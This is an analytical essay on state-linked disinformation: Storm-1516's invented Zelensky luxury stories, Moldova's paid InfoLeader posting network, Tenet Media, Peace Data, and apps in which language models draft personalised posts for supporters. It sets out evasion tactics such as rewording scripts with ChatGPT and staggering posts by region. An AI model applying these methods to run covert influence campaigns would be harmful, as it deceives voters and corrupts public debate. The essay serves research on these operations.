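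If everyone who repeats a theme that suits Moscow is treated as an unwitting collaborator, any critic of Ukraine's government can be dismissed as a mouthpiece. Researchers can reduce this danger by tracing specific invented claims instead of general opinions. Even then, a resemblance between two accounts of events is not enough to show that one spread from the other. *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* explains that a researcher must also establish which came first and that the later one derives from it. The opinion that Zelensky is corrupt is too common to trace, but the invented claim that his wife spent $1.1 million at Cartier has a known starting date and, as far as anyone has found, a single source.

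### Counting the posts that said "Cartier"

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), a paper by the Clemson group in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, measures how planted stories pass to ordinary users. It starts with 11 Storm-1516 stories released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as yachts, a Bugatti or a French vineyard. Almost nobody had used words like "Bugatti" together with the couple's name before, and it is hard to discuss the stories without them, so the words can be used to track that discussion.

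The researchers used a commercial monitoring tool to count the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky or Zelenska, and then how many of those also contained a story's keywords. Dividing the second number by the first gives the story's share of the conversation. If 500,000 posts mention Zelensky in a week and 40,000 of them also mention a Bugatti, the share is 8 percent.

They did this for nine weeks per story: four before its release, the week starting on the release date, and four more. That gave 99 weekly shares, to which they fitted the equation

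yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + … + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, and aᵢ is that story's normal level. Each Week variable is 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, and e is the variation the equation doesn't explain. B₀ is the average rise across the 11 stories in the release week, compared with the four weeks before.

Because a keyword count can't distinguish an accusation from a joke, the researchers also used a language model to label each of 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple as alleging corruption, debunking such an allegation, or doing neither. Finally, they compared Google's worldwide search index for each story with its index for Zelensky. The table shows the results, with changes in percentage points.

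| Period | Story's share of X posts | X posts alleging corruption | Story's share of Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

All three increases in the release week were statistically significant, as were the increase on X one week later and the increases on Google one and two weeks later. None of the other changes were statistically significant.

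This is the source of Linvill's figure of about 8 percent, which he gave in a December interview published in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). He said any marketing company would celebrate such a share.

The second column shows that the total share of posts alleging corruption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. If people who already thought Zelensky corrupt had simply swapped an older accusation for the "Bugatti" one, the share would have stayed level.

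#### How far to trust the numbers

The keyword result is strong because the words were almost absent beforehand and rose for all 11 stories. It is hard to think of another reason why thousands of people would suddenly connect Zelensky with Cartier. The exact size is less certain because it is based on only 11 cases. The 95 percent range, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 4 to 11 points.

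The corruption result needs more caution because it rests on the assumption that nothing else increased talk of corruption in the same weeks. Operators time their stories deliberately. They released the Cartier story just after Zelensky's visit to New York, when American aid was already a political issue, and real news could have increased talk of corruption at the same time. Such talk also spiked several times without any Storm-1516 story.

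A story's share of posts also depends on how much people are posting about other things. Posts about Zelensky averaged 75,000 a day but ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000. The same 3,000 posts would make up a fifth of the total on the quietest day and about half a percent on the busiest. The share also depends on the length of the period measured. SGDSN cites a Clemson estimate that another story, which claimed Ukraine had an Egyptian journalist murdered, appeared in 35 percent of posts mentioning Zelensky in the story's first 48 hours.

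Warren and colleagues describe each story as a dose that wears off and has to be repeated. They calculate that the 11 stories raised the share of posts about Zelensky that alleged corruption by about 10 percent over the whole 78 weeks. Because that share was 10 percent, the increase amounted to about one in every hundred posts about him.

They also suggest that the whole operation, which released roughly one story a week, may have accounted for 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen subjects throughout the period. This holds only if the other stories did as well as these 11, which made up only 17 percent of the known total. Stories about yachts and sports cars may be unusually catchy. Researchers are also more likely to discover a planted story if it spreads, so the known total probably omits some that didn't.

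### Who wrote the 8 percent

The study doesn't divide the posts by type of author. Patrick Warren said in the interview that monitoring tools often count messages without giving access to their text, and counts were enough for the main calculation. So the share could include ordinary believers, paid influencers, automated accounts and people mocking the story. The available evidence narrows down some of these groups.

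Debunkers were probably a small part. The language model classed only 0.3 percent of the sampled posts as fact-checks. Even if all of these had appeared in the 11 release weeks, they would have made up only about 2 percent of those weeks' posts (0.3 × 78/11), well short of 7.6 percent, assuming those weeks were about as busy as the others. The model could have missed some fact-checks because it was given only text. Someone who wrote "Zelensky's new Bugatti" above an image of a fact-check would have looked like a believer. When two research assistants labelled 299 of the posts by hand, the model's labels matched their final labels 73 percent of the time.

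Warren and colleagues also report that posts supporting the corruption theme outnumbered fact-checks by more than 27 to 1. This ratio is a poor measure of how well fact-checking countered Storm-1516, because the supporting posts include every allegation of corruption against Zelensky, most of which had nothing to do with the 11 stories.

Automated accounts are harder to rule out. The researchers repeated the analysis without the fifth of users who had the fewest followers, a group likely to contain many bots, and the effects were as large or larger. A filter based on follower counts might have missed Woke Martin, however, which had 306 empty followers. The researchers also note that the French investigation found no bot network promoting the stories. But SGDSN did find fake accounts, including 11 on X that it links to the old Internet Research Agency. It also cites research in which the ratings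 company NewsGuard found at least 194 fake users promoting the operation's stories in the comment sections of British and American news sites. Fake accounts therefore helped to introduce some stories, but nobody has shown that they wrote a large part of the 8 percent.

The Google results are the best sign that real people were involved, since there is no reason for a bot that posts on X to search for "Zelensky Bugatti". But the people searching may have included doubters and journalists as well as believers, and Google's index measures relative interest, not the number of people who searched.

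#### A few loud accounts

Paid influencers could have written only a small number of the posts, but much of the sharing seems to start with a few accounts. If the 20,000 English-language shares of the Cartier story include reposts, Megatron's single post accounted for nearly half of them. Bloomberg found that the X account Johnny Midnight, which had more than 630,000 followers, had published almost 60 of the more than 190 stories. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it and restored it a week later without comment.

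*Ukraine* (Linvill and Warren, 2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes another case. On 7 November 2024, two days after the US presidential election, a pro-Russian X account posted a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed as a Trump supporter. Users shared the post more than 26,000 times within about a day, and it drew 12.4 million views. The video had first appeared in late October on Discord, a chat platform, then passed through a fake Telegram channel, a separatist politician's account and a Russian state media page.

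Exposure to the Internet Research Agency's tweets was also highly concentrated in 2016, but the platform's owners, ranking and moderation have since changed. The more recent Storm-1516 cases are widely spread stories that investigators picked out, so they can't show how concentrated sharing usually is.

Many accounts can also help spread a story that comes from only a few sources. An account can repost something only once, so Megatron's 10,000 reposts came from about 10,000 accounts. Some of these accounts may not have belonged to real people, and most may have done nothing more than share the story once with a few followers.

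Even prominent accounts are hard to classify. In 2023, Linvill and Warren described Lord Bebo as an influencer whom Woke Martin had targeted, which suggested that the operation had drawn in someone unconnected to it. In 2025, they wrote that they believed whoever runs the account belongs to a network that recruits foreigners to spread Russian stories. The account's posts looked much the same in both years. If the later view is right, what looked like integration was still layering, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the posts alone.

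### From conversation to belief and policy

Warren and colleagues base their argument on agenda setting, the theory that media coverage influences which subjects people consider important and which features of them they discuss. A rise in the number of people talking about a Bugatti does not show that more people believe the story, and they don't claim it does. Earlier research on Twitter found that legislators tend to take up the subjects the public discusses, particularly those their own supporters discuss. A politician who sees supporters complaining about Zelensky's yachts may conclude that voters have turned against Ukraine, even if nobody has changed their mind.

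They also argue that earlier studies, including the one that found no effect from the Internet Research Agency's tweets, could have missed indirect influence. Those studies compare people who saw an operation's messages with people who didn't. Suppose the messages make the first group 3 points more hostile to Ukraine, and the second group hears the same stories from friends and becomes 2 points more hostile. The comparison will show a difference of only 1 point. The criticism is fair, but it is not evidence that indirect influence occurred.

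Support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans over about two years, as Russia wanted, but did not fall among Democrats. Many things other than the Russian operation could explain this, above all the positions of Republican leaders. Linvill and Warren wrote in 2025 that the operation's impact can't be known for sure. IGCC's *How Online Misinformation Paved the Way for America’s Pivot Away from Ukraine* argues that misinformation probably reinforced and sped up existing doubts among conservatives, but acknowledges that social media data can't fully explain the change.

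#### The yachts

The planted story most clearly linked to policymakers appeared in November 2023 and claimed that associates of Zelensky had used stolen Western aid to buy two yachts for $75 million. It named the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir. Anyone who looked them up could find that they had real ties to Zelensky, which had featured in the Pandora Papers, a 2021 investigation of offshore finance by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

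Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the story on X soon after it appeared. She wrote, in a post quoted by Warren and colleagues, that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war in our country's history". JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, cited the yachts to explain why he opposed more aid. According to a BBC investigation relayed by Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts*, he complained that some people would cut benefits and push grandparents into poverty so that Zelensky's ministers could buy bigger yachts.

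Brokers selling the yachts denied the story, and the Associated Press reported on 4 December that both boats were still for sale. Sara Swann of the fact-checking site PolitiFact was still addressing the claim in February 2024.

Both politicians therefore brought a planted story into a real debate about war funding. No published evidence suggests that either knew where it came from. SGDSN judges that most people who repeat Storm-1516 stories at this late stage do so opportunistically or even unwittingly, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a public statement.

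The yacht story is much less likely to have changed either politician's position. Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine since his 2022 Senate campaign, and Greene was also a long-standing opponent. The story gave them a vivid example for a case they were already making. Congress delayed the aid for months, partly because Republicans wanted tougher border measures in return, and approved it in April 2024.

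People were still repeating the example after that vote. Between 18 and 24 February 2025, a week in which President Trump publicly attacked Zelensky, NewsGuard found about 27,600 posts and articles that mentioned Zelensky alongside words such as "yacht", "villa" or "winery". According to the German broadcaster DW, there had been 1,050 in the previous six days. In the Clemson data, each story had faded within a few weeks of its release. The quarrel between the two presidents was apparently enough to bring these words back into use, and by then many of the people using them could have picked them up from Americans they knew and trusted.

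## People paid to post

Storm-1516 relies on people who repeat its stories for their own reasons, but other operators pay people to post. The best-documented case is from Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, because reporters from three newsrooms joined the paid network under false names and saved its instructions. Most of the network's recruits also posted under invented names, so the operators were paying mainly for their work rather than their reputations.

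### Recruiting and directing the InfoLeaders

The network grew out of the Victory Bloc, a political alliance controlled by Ilan Shor, a convicted Moldovan oligarch who fled to Moscow. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* (2025) follows the newspaper's reporter Natalia Zaharescu through the network's first months. In November 2024 the bloc's office called Zaharescu, who was known there as an activist named Irina, and offered her free training in using social networks.

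The training took place on Telegram. Russian-speaking organisers, who called themselves curators, posted video lessons during the day and held an audio call at about eight in the evening. They taught recruits to hide their phone numbers, disguise their internet connections and avoid using their real names. One curator recommended targeting elderly people, who vote most, and playing on their fears. The first group had 55 members when Zaharescu joined, and a second, opened in December, grew to about 500.

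Their first big exercise was a New Year dance on TikTok. Members filmed themselves dancing to the same tune, with on-screen slogans such as "gas for one leu". The ten with the most views would each win an iPhone. The curators hoped for a million views by 12 January. DFRLab's *Paid to post*, a study of the network's accounts, found only 22 to 27 posts for each campaign hashtag, although the group had about 400 members at the start. Some posts may have disappeared before the count, but many members probably did not take part.

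In February 2025 the curators began moving the most diligent activists into a paid project called InfoLider, or InfoLeader. They sent the recruits assignments every few days, in Russian and Romanian, mainly for Facebook and TikTok. Recruits submitted links to their posts through a Telegram bot, and checkers approved or rejected each link before the curators calculated the pay.

The curators wanted the posts to look unconnected. They told recruits to reword supplied texts with ChatGPT and to add posts about their hobbies. Only the hashtags had to stay unchanged. DFRLab reports that curators admitted misspelling some hashtags to track how far they spread. Recruits also had to like, share and comment on one another's posts. A curator known as Adam told them that the project would have to become "an internet bot farm", but one that looked like several different people sharing news.

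Staggered assignments helped disguise the campaign. Separate groups covered the south, centre and north of the country, and some received an assignment two or three days after the others, so a topic started by the southern group would seem to be catching on elsewhere.

According to Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025), recruits' first assignments were posts about Moldova's historical figures. They then moved on to unfounded accusations that President Maia Sandu was involved in drug trafficking and that the authorities planned to rig the vote. About 27 percent of the posts DFRLab collected mentioned Sandu's party, the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS).

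#### What the work paid

A coordinator offered the BBC's undercover reporter 3,000 lei a month, about $170, according to Radio Moldova's *Russia-funded network bribing Moldovans in election interference plot, BBC finds*. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II). Crypto salaries, the comrade and the enemy* shows that pay depended on output. In a month with a target of 100 posts, a recruit who published at least 81 earned 3,000 lei, and one who published 61 to 80 earned 2,800. The minimum was 600 lei, for completing 30 to 40 percent of the target. NordNews reporters heard of payments of up to 5,000 lei, according to Moldova Live's *Five months undercover*.

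Măriuța Nistor, the second Ziarul de Gardă reporter to join, received $70 in cryptocurrency for June. The checkers had approved 26 of her 29 links, so she earned about $2.70 per approved post. A recruit who published all 100 posts for 3,000 lei would have earned about $1.70 per post.

### What 55 million views amount to

By August 2025 the project had recruited about 200 people, not all of them active. DFRLab collected data on 253 accounts. These had published 28,708 posts on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram and drawn 55,367,950 views, or about 1,930 views per post. DFRLab chose accounts partly by how often they posted and how closely their messages matched the known assignments, so the data could include some outsiders and miss some recruits.

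Moldova has about 2.4 million inhabitants, so the total equals 23 views per person. Not every Moldovan necessarily saw the posts, because one person can watch dozens of videos, many viewers may live abroad, and the recruits looked at one another's work. If all 253 accounts had viewed every post once, they would have supplied about 13 percent of the views.

The likes are even harder to interpret, because they averaged 77 a post, fewer than the number of recruits told to like each other's content. Martinescu and Dima, in *A Data Driven Analysis*, a study of the online debate before the election, add that bots and paid promotion inflate view counts. They treat such figures as clues to how a platform can be exploited rather than as a measure of its audience.

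PAS won the election with 55 of the 101 seats. ODIHR (2025), the election observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said jointly with other observers that the vote was competitive but marred by foreign interference, illegal funding and widespread disinformation. In *Tactici, tehnici și proceduri de manipulare folosite de Rusia* (2025), a report published five days after the vote, the Moldovan government's Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare Dezinformării judged that foreign interference had a limited immediate effect on the election.

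That judgement covers far more than the InfoLeaders. Välisluureamet (2026), Estonia's foreign intelligence service, cites open sources suggesting that Moscow spent around $150 million on its whole campaign in Moldova, and adds, "And it lost." If 200 recruits had each earned 3,000 lei a month from February to September, their wages would have totalled about $270,000, less than 0.2 percent of the $150 million.

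The election result doesn't show what effect the posts had, because PAS might have won by the same margin or a larger one without them. The performance of Moldova Mare, the party the network favoured, doesn't show it either, because the electoral commission barred the party two days before the vote.

### What the recruits knew

People paid to post can know what the job is without knowing which politician it helps, where the money comes from or whether the content is false. The InfoLeaders clearly knew what the job was, because their curators described it openly and the quotas, pseudonyms and supplied hashtags were obviously not part of ordinary conversation.

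At least at first, most also knew who the political client was, since they had trained as activists for Shor's bloc. This became less clear as the election approached. Curators told them that InfoLider accounts must contain nothing about the Victory Bloc, because the project worked only as the bloc's "friends". On 13 September, two weeks before the vote, the southern group learned that it had new friends in Moldova Mare, led by Victoria Furtună. Recruits chosen to promote her had to delete every trace of the bloc from their accounts.

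Many recruits also heard where the money came from. In February, Adam told Zaharescu's group that their pay came "directly from Moscow" and asked them to use accounts at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank with links to the defence ministry. But he later offered to send euros to Nistor's Moldovan bank card from Germany, France or Britain, and said he already paid many people that way. Someone who joined late and was paid by such a transfer may have known less about the source of the money.

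A curator's statements to recruits don't prove who paid them. Ziarul de Gardă could not trace the sender of Nistor's cryptocurrency. The BBC recorded a coordinator, Alina Juc, asking Moscow for money, but could not establish who sent it. The BBC did link the network to Shor through Evrazia, a Russian non-profit organisation under British, American and EU sanctions for allegedly bribing Moldovans to vote against joining the EU. The Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare a Dezinformării makes the same connection, but its report relies on the three newsrooms' investigations, so it is not independent confirmation. Taken together, the evidence for Russian funding is strong, but nobody has published a complete trail from a Russian office to a recruit's account.

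It is much less certain whether the recruits thought they were spreading falsehoods. Some protested in January when they had to write that the capital, Chișinău, was close to bankruptcy. Adam replied that they were not "an enthusiasts' club" and had to carry out assignments whatever they thought of them. Others may have disliked the government and believed most of what they posted. No one has surveyed a representative sample of the recruits. Those who knew about the Russian money were witting participants whether or not they believed what they posted.

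#### Whose accounts they used

Recruits usually posted under pseudonyms, so their audience did not see a neighbour's name. Adam advised each person to have three accounts that they would not mind losing. Recruits then had to find friends for these accounts, at least 300 on Facebook in February and 1,000 to 1,500 by election day. One recruit told the group that they kept separate accounts for the bloc and for InfoLider so that the two would not overlap.

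The operators therefore gave up most of the trust that a real person's own account might have earned, although recruits did show their faces in the New Year videos.

Juc also offered the BBC's reporter 200 lei an hour to question people on the streets of Chișinău about the election and secretly record those who supported the pro-Russian opposition. The organisers planned to use the results as evidence of fraud if PAS won. An AI-run account could publish an invented poll, but recording residents required people on the ground.

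### Recruits who knew less

When operators hire people, they can also hide who the client is or where the money comes from. This happened, or allegedly happened, to influencers in Romania's 2024 presidential election, American commentators at the company Tenet Media, and freelance writers for a fake news outlet called Peace Data.

| Recruits | The task | The client | The money | False content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
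| Moldova's InfoLeaders | Known | Mostly known | Many heard it came from Moscow | Unclear |
| Romanian influencers | Known | Apparently hidden | Apparently hidden | The script made no factual claim |
| Tenet commentators | Known | Hidden, prosecutors allege | Hidden, prosecutors allege | Mostly their own opinions |
| Peace Data writers | Known | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly their own articles |

#### Romania's influencers

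Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the TikTok campaign. According to the documents, influencers took paid work through a marketing platform, making videos about the qualities of an ideal president that shared a hashtag but named no candidate. Comments under the videos then promoted Georgescu. The documents compared the method to earlier Russian operations. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

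Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the hashtag campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was running its own candidate against Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him. If Snoop is right, a rival party paid for the videos that helped Georgescu, and the hashtag campaign is not evidence that Russia paid the influencers.

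According to the documents, a single TikTok user separately gave about $381,000 to other users who promoted Georgescu. The recipients would have had a much better idea of whom they were helping.

Romania barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. An influencer in the campaign could have sincerely agreed with the scripted line that a president should be balanced and upright, but had no way to tell from those words who would benefit.

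#### Tenet Media

An American indictment made public on 4 September 2024 accused two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee. The indictment does not name the company, but its details match Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. According to prosecutors, the company's two founders knew that their backers were Russian, while at least two of the commentators were told that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a wealthy Belgian banker who did not exist.

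These commentators were paid more because they already had large audiences. One contract promised $400,000 a month for four videos a week, more than 2,300 times what an InfoLeader could earn. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew over 16 million views on YouTube. The Russian money came to about 60 cents per YouTube view, compared with roughly a tenth of a cent in wages per view in Moldova. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the money also paid for production and the videos appeared on other sites, but trusted people clearly cost far more than pseudonymous ones.

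Most of the videos were about American politics, and their hosts apparently said what they would have said anyway, but prosecutors describe attempts to steer them. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, one of the RT employees asked for coverage that blamed Ukraine and the United States, and a founder reported that a commentator was happy to cover it. The commentator may not have known that the request came from RT.

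These are allegations. Prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiring to launder money and violate the foreign-agent registration law, and said both were at large. They did not charge the founders or the commentators in that case. Several commentators said they were victims of the scheme. Tenet closed within days, and YouTube removed its channel. In February 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal cases under the foreign-agent law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made similar prosecutions less likely.

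#### Peace Data

Peace Data presented itself as an independent news organisation with a left-wing outlook. On 1 September 2020, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages connected to it. Facebook linked the accounts and pages to people who had worked on earlier campaigns by the Internet Research Agency, and said these people had recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. This is Facebook's finding about its own platform, based partly on account records that outsiders cannot see, whereas the Tenet indictment makes allegations that prosecutors would still have to prove.

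The site's supposed editors had invented names and computer-generated faces, but its writers were real people, and many already held the views they expressed about wars and corruption. They gave the site authentic work and real bylines, much as the Indian and Latin American researchers did for the fake research centre that OpenAI exposed in October 2026.

The operation had little time to grow. Facebook removed its two pages when about 14,000 accounts followed them, and Peace Data shut down soon afterwards. The writers then had to explain to other editors why they had written for a Russian front.

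### What limits recruitment

Wages were a small part of what the Moldovan network needed. The southern curator told recruits that the organisers had telephoned 12,000 activists and 10,000 sympathisers to recruit just over 200 InfoLeaders. By his figures, they called about 110 people for each one they kept. Shor's organisation already had lists of supporters from earlier campaigns. An operator without such lists would first have had to find 22,000 people to call.

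The work also needed constant supervision. Some InfoLeaders submitted old posts as new, and one had apparently submitted the same post from February repeatedly. Others needed reminding that "personal" posts must still be political, and the curator for the south announced that nobody would be paid for posting a recipe. Each new region, quota and exception gave the curators more to explain during the evening calls.

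Late wages nearly stopped the project a month before the election. On 25 August recruits received a message, deleted within seconds, saying that the project was closing for lack of funds. The curators insisted that the money was coming and blamed overworked accountants. By early September recruits were complaining that they had families to support and no longer felt like working, and the curators suspended assignments for ten days. July's pay began to arrive around 10 September, 18 days before the vote. A network of AI-run accounts could also lose its funding, but it would not depend on workers who might stop posting when their pay was late.

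#### Leaks

Paid recruits can disclose what they learn. Zaharescu infiltrated Shor's organisation in 2024 and exposed it in print under her own name. A week after the second part of that investigation appeared, the bloc called the same number to invite "Irina" to its training, because nobody had removed her from the database. The curators expelled her in March 2025, a few days after she submitted her false identity for payment. Her colleague Nistor joined the training the following month. The BBC's reporter and one from NordNews were also inside related groups, and the NordNews reporter became a team leader for the street polls.

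One leak can expose many recruits. The BBC used its access to the Telegram groups to look for the same patterns elsewhere and identified 90 TikTok accounts. DFRLab published a larger list four days before the vote, by which time platforms had removed most of the accounts on it. The shared hashtags that let curators count posts also helped outsiders find those posts.

An operator can reduce this danger by telling recruits less, as Peace Data did, because writers can't reveal who is paying them if they don't know. But an operator posing as an ordinary employer has to behave like one, and can't easily ask a writer to use three false names or accuse a president of trafficking drugs. Deception therefore suits work that an honest person might accept, and becomes riskier as the assignments become more obviously dishonest.

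#### After the vote

The activity in Moldova continued after it was exposed. In August 2026 the Moldovan group WatchDog.MD described a network of 154 Facebook accounts that promoted messages favourable to Shor and the Kremlin. Rusu (2026), in *Un Nou Ambalaj pentru Vechea Propagandă*, found that most of them had appeared after the election, once journalists and researchers had exposed the older ones. Only 22 came from the network that WatchDog.MD had reported to Meta the year before. Monthly output from just over 50 of the most influential accounts rose from 937 posts in October 2025 to about 2,900 the following spring.

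Nobody has shown that people are being paid to run these accounts. Rusu says the data support coordination, but that linking the accounts to a foreign state would require evidence about their operators, payments or technical equipment. The same caution applies to 259 inauthentic TikTok accounts described in Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare Dezinformării's *Raport pentru constientizarea publica a manipularii informationale* (2026). They drew about 115.6 million views between January and mid-April 2026, roughly 8,000 a post, four times the InfoLeaders' average. If software ran most of them, paying people may have done little to increase the earlier network's views.

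The courts have so far dealt with other parts of Shor's organisation, not with the InfoLeaders' posts. In July 2026 a court gave suspended sentences for electoral corruption to three people whom Ziarul de Gardă had filmed during its 2024 infiltration (Rosca, 2026, *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În slujba Moscovei”, condamnați*). Prosecutors said they would appeal. In November they sent another case against Shor to trial, over more than $452,000 in alleged illegal funding for a political party (Rosca, 2026, *Trimis în instanță*).

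Some politicians get similar work done without paying for it. Martinescu and Dima studied 2,171 TikTok entries from accounts linked to Vasile Costiuc, who leads a populist Moldovan party. The accounts repeatedly posted the same scripts, and some urged viewers to share the clips and flood TikTok with new accounts of their own. Viewers who do so may already have friends who trust them.

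## Apps that give supporters AI-written posts

Anyone who searches for one of the scripts on the accounts linked to Costiuc can find the other copies. A language model avoids this by writing a different version for each supporter, which is the basis of what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. At least one company sells software for this, but researchers know very little about how many people have posted such messages or who has seen them.

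### How the loop works

Suppose a party wants voters to blame the council for the brown water, and 5,000 of its supporters have installed its app. The process that Kunst and colleagues describe would run roughly like this:

1. Software monitors social media and reports that complaints about water are spreading.
2. An organiser gives the app one instruction, such as "blame the council". In an "autopilot" mode, AI finds a divisive subject and drafts the instruction with little human help.
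3. A language model turns the instruction into thousands of posts, using each supporter's background, earlier posts and way of writing. A retired engineer might get a paragraph about corroded pipes, and a student a sarcastic joke.
4. Each supporter gets a notification, reads the draft, changes it if they wish and posts it from their own account. The app may reward them with points or money.
5. Software measures the reactions. The organiser uses the results to adjust the next instruction, and the most successful posts help train the language model.

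Kunst and colleagues put this loop together from product descriptions, advertising, leaked documents and journalism. It combines features of several products and doesn't describe any single campaign. The third step is less certain than the rest, because the studies they cite have conflicting results on how well a model can imitate one person's writing.

### Whose account and whose words

The paper separates cyborg propaganda from older methods by asking who owns the account and who writes the words.

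| | A person writes the words | Software writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented account | Troll farm | Bot network |
| Real person's own account | Grassroots action | Cyborg propaganda |

Moldova's InfoLeaders fall between a troll farm and a bot network because real people ran fake accounts and used ChatGPT to reword the texts they received.

These two questions aren't enough to identify cyborg propaganda. A woman who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own complaint about the water also posts machine-written words on a real account, but nobody told her what to say. Kunst and colleagues define cyborg propaganda by its coordination hub, which sets what thousands of people will say and when. Other researchers use "cyborg" for an account that switches between automated and human behaviour. In cyborg propaganda, the account can behave like any other because the automation happens before the draft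 reaches the supporter.

### Act.IL, Greenfly, LogiVote and GoLaxy

Kunst and colleagues cite products including Act.IL, Greenfly, LogiVote and GoLaxy as evidence that the technology exists. These four differ in whether real people posted and whether AI wrote the posts.

| Product | Did real supporters post? | Did AI write their posts? | What outsiders have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act.IL | Yes | No sign of it | Visits, retweets and top comments in a few campaigns |
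| Greenfly | Yes, according to the company | No sign of it | Nothing; the figures are the company's own |
| LogiVote | It has clients, but the number of people posting is unknown | Yes, by design | Nothing published |
| GoLaxy | No evidence of it | It wrote for invented people | Fake accounts at an early stage |

#### Act.IL

Act.IL, a smartphone app active from June 2017 until 2022, gave supporters of Israel "missions" such as liking a comment or sharing or reporting a post. Users could draw on a library of talking points and images. The app's founder, Yarden Ben Yosef, told The Forward that he had refused companies' offers to build him a botnet. "We believe in real people," he said. The Forward described the users as volunteers, but The Intercept (2017) reported that the organisers had seeded the app with paid activists.

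DFRLab's *How a “Political Astroturfing” App Coordinates Pro-Israel Influence Operations* (2019) tracked the response to an appeal that Act.IL sent to its roughly 17,500 registered accounts in May 2019, during two days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. The page it linked to received about 300 visits. Act.IL also asked users to like and retweet five tweets from little-known accounts. Together, the tweets got 59 retweets from 28 accounts, two of which appeared to belong to Act.IL's chief executive and chief operating officer.

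DFRLab puts the activation rate at 0.07 percent, the average of 12 retweets per tweet divided by the number of registered accounts. Using the 28 different accounts instead of that average gives 0.16 percent. Both figures leave out people who only pressed "like" or helped on Facebook.

A few helpers could achieve more in Facebook's comment sections. In 2018, after Israeli forces killed 60 Palestinians at the Gaza border, The Forward's *Pro-Israel Crowd Sourcing App Targets Media Over Gaza Bloodshed* found that comments the app had told users to like were the top comments on more than a dozen posts by major news outlets. BuzzFeed News found that one user's almost identical comments were among the most liked on posts by five news organisations. A comment competes only with others under the same article, so a modest number of likes can put it in front of everyone who opens the discussion.

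#### Greenfly

Greenfly sells software that sends photos, videos and instructions to people who then post them. Kunst and colleagues quote its offer to "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". According to Greenfly's *The Biden for President Campaign Launches First-of-Its-Kind Digital Ambassador Program*, Joe Biden's campaign used the software to activate thousands of advocates, and more than 80 percent of the campaign's surrogates shared material. The Verge also reported that the campaign used Greenfly, but took the 80 percent figure from the company's website. Surrogates speak publicly for a candidate, so their willingness to share is a poor guide to how ordinary supporters would behave.

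Greenfly's *The Democratic Party Connects With TikTok Creators and Influencers* describes a similar hub that gave supporters party talking points. It reports that the party's programme generated over 83 million impressions. An impression is one display of a post, so a person who scrolled past ten of the posts would count ten times.

Greenfly's clients had a coordination hub and real supporters, but apparently no AI tool to write the supporters' posts. Greenfly's *Maximize Organic Reach on Social Media With Advocacy for Political Campaigns* tells campaigns that advocates add "their own spin, story, commentary". The company also markets itself to sports teams, with software that recognises players and sponsors' logos and sends athletes pictures of themselves.

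#### LogiVote

LogiVote fits the definition best. According to Kunst and colleagues, it writes a unique comment for each user to post on their own account, and its sellers have approached campaign professionals across the political spectrum. The paper reports confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, based on investigative reporting by Rory White of Canada's National Observer. It presents this reporting as independent evidence, although White is one of the paper's 15 authors.

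A confirmed client is better evidence than an advertisement, but it does not show how many supporters posted LogiVote's comments, how often they changed them or how many people read them.

#### GoLaxy

Kunst and colleagues say that GoLaxy, a Beijing company linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extends and automates Act.IL's model. However, Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, who examined the 399 pages of leaked GoLaxy documents with a colleague, Brett Goldstein, calls the company's personas "fake but highly realistic AI-generated bots" in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy profiles the people it wants to influence and approaches them through these personas. A cyborg propaganda app would also need profiles of its own supporters so that it could copy their voices.

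According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), GoLaxy was short of money and struggled even to create fake accounts on Facebook. Each persona posted from one device with a stable internet address and kept to one time zone, to look like a real user. A company with thousands of willing volunteers would have had little need for such disguises. GoLaxy denied the claims about its work when The New York Times asked about them. Even if the documents are accurate, GoLaxy belongs with the bot networks.

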